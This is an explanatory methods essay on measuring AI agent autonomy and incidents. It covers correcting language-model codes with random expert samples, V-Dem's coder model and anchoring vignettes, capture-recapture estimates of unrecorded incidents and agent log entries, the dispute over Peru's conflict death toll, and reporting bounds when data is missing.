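Error rates measured on cases that are easy to check may not hold for other cases. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used an AI judge to decide whether points from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. The judge had a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968, measured on a sample with no pairs of human reviewers. The paper applies these figures to such pairs anyway, and calls this "a plausible but untested assumption". A team coding agents' autonomy would make a similar assumption if it measured error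 rates on products with free accounts and used them to correct the codes for enterprise platforms behind logins.

### Combining cheap codes with a few expert ones

Design-based supervised learning doesn't require error rates to be the same everywhere. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed it for studies in which a language model codes every document and experts code a random sample. Each case gets a corrected value:

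corrected value = prediction + (R / π) × (expert code − prediction)

R is 1 if an expert coded the case and 0 otherwise, and π is the case's chance of entering the expert sample. In the simplest version, the prediction is just the non-expert code.

Suppose a language model marks 150 of the 300 approval codes (60 configurations times five actions) "Not required". Experts then code 60 of the 300, chosen at random, so π is 0.2 and each checked code represents five. They find four "Not required" codes that the model missed and one that it wrongly added. The net undercount of three in the sample represents 15 in the full dataset, so the estimate rises from 150 to 165, or 55% of the codes. Its margin of error is about 6 percentage points, compared with about 11 for an estimate from the 60 expert codes alone.

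The full method also trains a second model to predict the expert code from the non-expert code and other facts about the case, such as the vendor. Researchers can then use the corrected values in a regression to test, for example, whether larger companies sell agents with more autonomy.

The expert sample has to be random because the experts' findings are used to estimate the errors in codes that nobody checked. Suppose the experts choose 60 codes from well-documented products, where the model makes no mistakes. The correction will be zero and the estimate will stay at 50%, however many mistakes the model made elsewhere. Weighting cannot fix this because poorly documented products had no chance of being selected.

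The codes don't need equal chances of being checked, as long as the team knows the chances and none is zero. The team could check half of the difficult codes and a tenth of the easy ones, then count each checked difficult code twice and each checked easy code ten times.

Small error rates can greatly affect a regression. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, the labels were 90% accurate, but 95% confidence intervals computed from them without correction contained the true value only 40% of the time. They also estimated the share of texts in each category for a series of real datasets, using 100 expert labels per dataset. For a misinformation dataset that the language model labeled with 77.6% accuracy, the uncorrected intervals contained the true value 0.6% of the time, and the corrected intervals contained it 96.2% of the time.

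The saving in expert work was smaller. On the misinformation data, the typical error fell from 5.0 points with expert labels alone to 4.3 with the combined method, about the same improvement as adding 35% more expert labels. On a dataset where the model was only 60.8% accurate, the error fell from 5.0 to 4.9. The method is therefore mainly useful for making the model's codes safe to use, and it saves much expert work only when those codes are already good.

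The method doesn't repair individual rows. In the example with 300 codes, a case that the model missed gets a corrected value of 5 and a false alarm gets −4. These values average out correctly but aren't useful to a buyer looking up one product. The method also treats the expert codes as true, so they should rest on logged tests where possible. And because it needs all the documents at the start, the team has to draw a new expert sample after a major round of product updates.

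### V-Dem's model of its coders

Some questions have no definitive test. Whether an agent is at L3 or L4 is partly a judgment, and two coders can agree on every fact about a product but disagree about where L4 begins. Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project based at the University of Gothenburg, has the same problem with questions such as how far a government respects freedom from political killings. It has recruited over 4,200 country experts, and about five of them independently rate each country for each year.

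Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues (2026), in *The V–Dem Measurement Model*, treat the thing being rated as a latent trait, a quantity on a continuous scale that nobody can observe directly. Each coder perceives it with some error and then converts the perception into a category, using personal thresholds. For an agent, the probability that a coder chooses level k would be:

P(level k) = F((τ_k − z) / σ) − F((τ_(k−1) − z) / σ)

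Here z is the product's true position, τ_k is the coder's boundary between level k and the next, σ is the size of the coder's typical errors, and F is the cumulative normal curve.

Suppose a product's position is 0.6 and two coders both make typical errors of 0.5. Coder A places the boundary between L3 and L4 at 0.5, and coder B places it at 1.0. Coder A will rate the product L4 or higher 58% of the time, but coder B only 21% of the time. Averaging their ratings would treat this difference as a disagreement about the product.

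The model estimates these quantities together. A coder who consistently rates cases one level lower than everyone else is strict but reliable, so the model adjusts for the strictness. A coder whose ratings are sometimes too high and sometimes too low has a large σ, so the model gives those ratings less weight. Each case gets an estimate and an interval, which is wider when there are fewer coders or when they disagree more than their thresholds can explain.

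Repeated ratings of an unchanged case can make coders look more reliable than they are. When no expert changes a country's rating for several years, V-Dem counts the whole period as one observation. A team that rechecks agents every month should do the same, because repeated confirmations of an unchanged row aren't independent judgments.

The model assumes that coders are right on average after adjusting for their thresholds. If all five make the same mistake, the model can't correct it, and the interval will be misleadingly narrow. V-Dem uses the model only for questions of judgment and has research assistants code directly observable facts. For agents, that would mean using the model for autonomy levels but not for whether a payment needs approval, which a test can usually answer.

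### Anchoring vignettes

Most V-Dem experts rate only one country, so a low score could mean a repressive government or a strict expert. V-Dem therefore asks some experts to rate a second country over a long period, and others to rate several countries for a single year. It also uses anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of imaginary cases that experts can rate without special knowledge. Everyone reads the same facts, so differences in the ratings show how strictly each expert uses the scale.

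A vignette for agents could read:

> An agent handles a small company's supplier accounts. Each morning it plans its own work and starts without showing anyone the plan. It emails suppliers and pays invoices of up to $500 without asking, but waits for an employee to approve larger payments. The employee can pause the agent and ask it to redo a step, but can't edit its plan or take over its work. Which level from L1 to L5 fits best?

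This description falls near the boundary between L3 and L4. The employee can give feedback and have work redone, as at L3, but mainly approves consequential actions, as at L4. A coder who answers L3 probably has a higher threshold for L4 than one who answers L4. A single answer could be a mistake, so each boundary needs more than one vignette.

V-Dem's vignettes likewise name no country or year, and each is aimed at a particular threshold. In its 2018 update, V-Dem replaced the worst-performing vignettes, about 20% of the total, which is a good reason to try vignettes for agents on a few coders first.

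### Are 30 products enough?

Pemstein and colleagues don't give a minimum number of coders or shared cases. V-Dem typically has five coders per case. Its estimates for years before 1900 mostly rest on one coder and are much less certain. Even with thousands of experts, V-Dem has too few shared ratings to compare countries fully.

A dataset of agents has an advantage here because five coders could each rate all 30 products, giving 150 ratings from which to estimate 55 quantities: 30 product positions, plus four thresholds and one error size for each coder. Having every coder also rate two vignettes for each of the four boundaries would add 40 ratings and help most at boundaries with few real products nearby. If only three products are near the boundary between L1 and L2, for example, it is hard to estimate where each coder puts that boundary from the ratings of real products alone.

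Thirty products are therefore enough to fit a simple version of the model, but not to rank every product. Suppose the products' positions follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, and each coder's typical error is 0.5. Even if coders could report exact positions instead of levels, five coders could distinguish two products with 95% confidence only if the products were at least about 0.6 apart. Neighbouring products in the middle of the ranking would be about 0.08 apart. The model could separate chat assistants from highly autonomous agents, but the order within each group would be mostly noise.

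V-Dem's *Methodology* advises users to treat a difference as real when two intervals don't overlap. V-Dem's published intervals cover 68%, so the test is fairly lenient. If two products had the same autonomy and equally precise, independent estimates, their intervals would fail to overlap about 16% of the time. Pemstein and colleagues call non-overlap a reasonable rule of thumb but prefer to calculate the probability of a difference directly from the model. Thirty products form 435 pairs, so a team comparing all of them should use this stricter method.

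### Estimating incidents that no source recorded

Better coding can't recover an incident that is missing from the dataset. Capture-recapture, a method that biologists use to count animals, estimates how many such incidents there are from the overlap between two incomplete lists:

total = (number in list 1 × number in list 2) / number in both

Suppose one source has 60 incidents involving agents, another has 40, and 20 appear in both. The first source contains half of the second source's incidents. If it also contains half of all incidents, the total is 60/0.5, or 120. The two sources together list 80 different incidents, so an estimated 40 are missing from both.

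The calculation assumes that appearing in one source doesn't make an incident more likely to appear in the other. That is doubtful even if the sources never copy each other. Suppose there are 200 incidents, half of them involving famous products. The first source records 50% of the famous ones and 10% of the rest, and the second records 35% and 5%. They will have about 60 and 40 incidents, as before, with about 18 in both. The estimate is then 133 incidents in total, which accounts for fewer than half of the about 120 that both sources missed.

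The AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor would be a poor choice for this method. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) says they probably draw on substantially overlapping sources, which would make the estimate too low. They also define incidents slightly differently, and the OECD monitor sometimes combines several events into one story. Both differences can hide true matches, which would make the estimate too high, and nobody knows whether this effect is larger than that of the overlapping sources.

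A dataset that already includes the other lists can't use them for a capture-recapture estimate. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), which describes a collection of aviation accident records, dropped a planned estimate of this kind because the two outside compilations it would have used were already part of the corpus. The overlap would only have measured how the software had read the files.

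In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) tested the method on AI agents whose true total number of actions was known. The experiment replayed recorded sessions, with 316 to 353 actions per run, and shut down the programs that carried records to two logs. Both logs lost records in the same outages. Estimates from these two logs alone were on average 54 actions too low, and their 95% intervals contained the true total in only 10 of 277 runs.

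Adding a different kind of source, a record of what the agents had changed by the end of each run, raised the figure to 269 of 277. Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs for technical reasons. If all of those were counted as failures, the figure would be 269 of 300, or about 90%.

A small violation of the assumptions can invalidate the result without any visible sign. In a separate simulation, Theodoro made the logs more likely to lose actions that couldn't appear in the end record. When those actions were lost a fifth more often, the intervals contained the true total only 19% of the time, although they were barely wider than before. Matching records by what an action did, instead of by an exact identifier, cut the success rate in one environment from 95% to 40%. Public incident reports have no shared identifier, so a team would have to match them by description.

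### The dispute over deaths in Peru

Conflict researchers have argued about such estimates for years. Peru's Truth and Reconciliation Commission used capture-recapture to estimate that about 69,000 people died in the country's internal conflict between 1980 and 2000. Its statisticians had six lists of victims and merged four of them into one, leaving three to compare. With three lists, researchers can allow for dependence between pairs, but they still have to make an assumption about the victims missing from all three.

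Silvio Rendón later challenged the commission's method and produced different figures. Defenders of the original study replied that his estimate of the deaths caused by the Shining Path guerrillas was impossible because it was lower than the number already on record. They also argued that his method had selection bias.

That reply was a strong objection to Rendón's figure, but it didn't prove the commission's figure was right. *Estimating the Number of Fatal Victims of the Peruvian Internal Armed Conflict* (2019) added a large new dataset and estimated 58,234 deaths in a conservative analysis and 65,958 in a liberal one. Both estimates are below the commission's total, the lower one by about 11,000.

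More data can't fully settle such disputes. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021), which applies its approach to civilian deaths in Kosovo, explains that models that differ only in their assumptions about unrecorded victims can fit the recorded ones equally well and still give arbitrarily different totals. It concludes that researchers who can't justify an assumption shouldn't publish an estimate.

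A less drastic option is to show how the total changes with the assumption. Theodoro does this with the odds ratio between two sources, which is 1 if they are independent and 2 if appearing in one doubles the odds of appearing in the other. In the example with 60, 40 and 20 incidents, 40 appear only in the first source, 20 only in the second and 20 in both. The number missing from both is the odds ratio × 40 × 20 / 20. Adding the 80 recorded incidents gives a total of 120 for an odds ratio of 1, 160 for 2 and 200 for 3. A team that considers anything from 1 to 3 plausible should report 120 to 200 incidents. Even the lower figure would be too high if the sources tend to cover different incidents, as a database of consumer complaints and one of business failures might.

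### Reporting bounds

A team with no error rates, expert sample or second source can still report bounds by coding every unknown at its lowest possible value and then at its highest. In the earlier example, this gave a range of 33% to 78% for the share of products that require approval for payments. The method requires no assumption about why the information is missing, but the known codes must be correct.

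The bounds on the share of agents with a stop control depend on which codes count as unknown. Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues indexed, 20 have a documented stop control, four don't, and the other six are unknown. If those four really have none, between 67% and 87% of the 30 have one. If the coders just found no description of one, the upper bound is 100%. A researcher should therefore check whether the code is "None" or "None found" before calculating the range.

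Bounds can also show whether a ranking survives the missing information. Suppose three vendors each have ten configurations:

| Vendor | Allow unapproved spending | Don't allow it | Unknown | Possible share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 1 | 2 | 70–90% |
| B | 4 | 5 | 1 | 40–50% |
| C | 3 | 2 | 5 | 30–80% |

One vendor certainly ranks above another only if its lowest possible share is higher than the other's highest possible share. By that test, vendor A is certainly above vendor B, but vendor C could be above or below either of them. Vendor A comes first whether a researcher codes every unknown low or every unknown high, but if vendor A's unknowns are all low and vendor C's are all high, vendor C leads by 80% to 70%.

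The Index's autonomy levels hold up poorly under the same test. Of the six task agents that Caro-Burnett also scored, only Browser Use has a level (L5) above the whole range of every other agent. The ranges of the other five all overlap or meet, so their order depends on which configuration a reader considers. Browser Use may also lose its lead if a researcher treats its user controls as unknown, because that lowers its lowest possible level.

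Wide bounds help a team decide what to check next. Settling vendor B's one unknown wouldn't affect the comparison between vendors A and C, but testing two of vendor C's five unknowns might settle that comparison. If neither configuration allows unapproved spending, vendor C's highest possible share falls to 60%, and vendor A's share is certainly higher.
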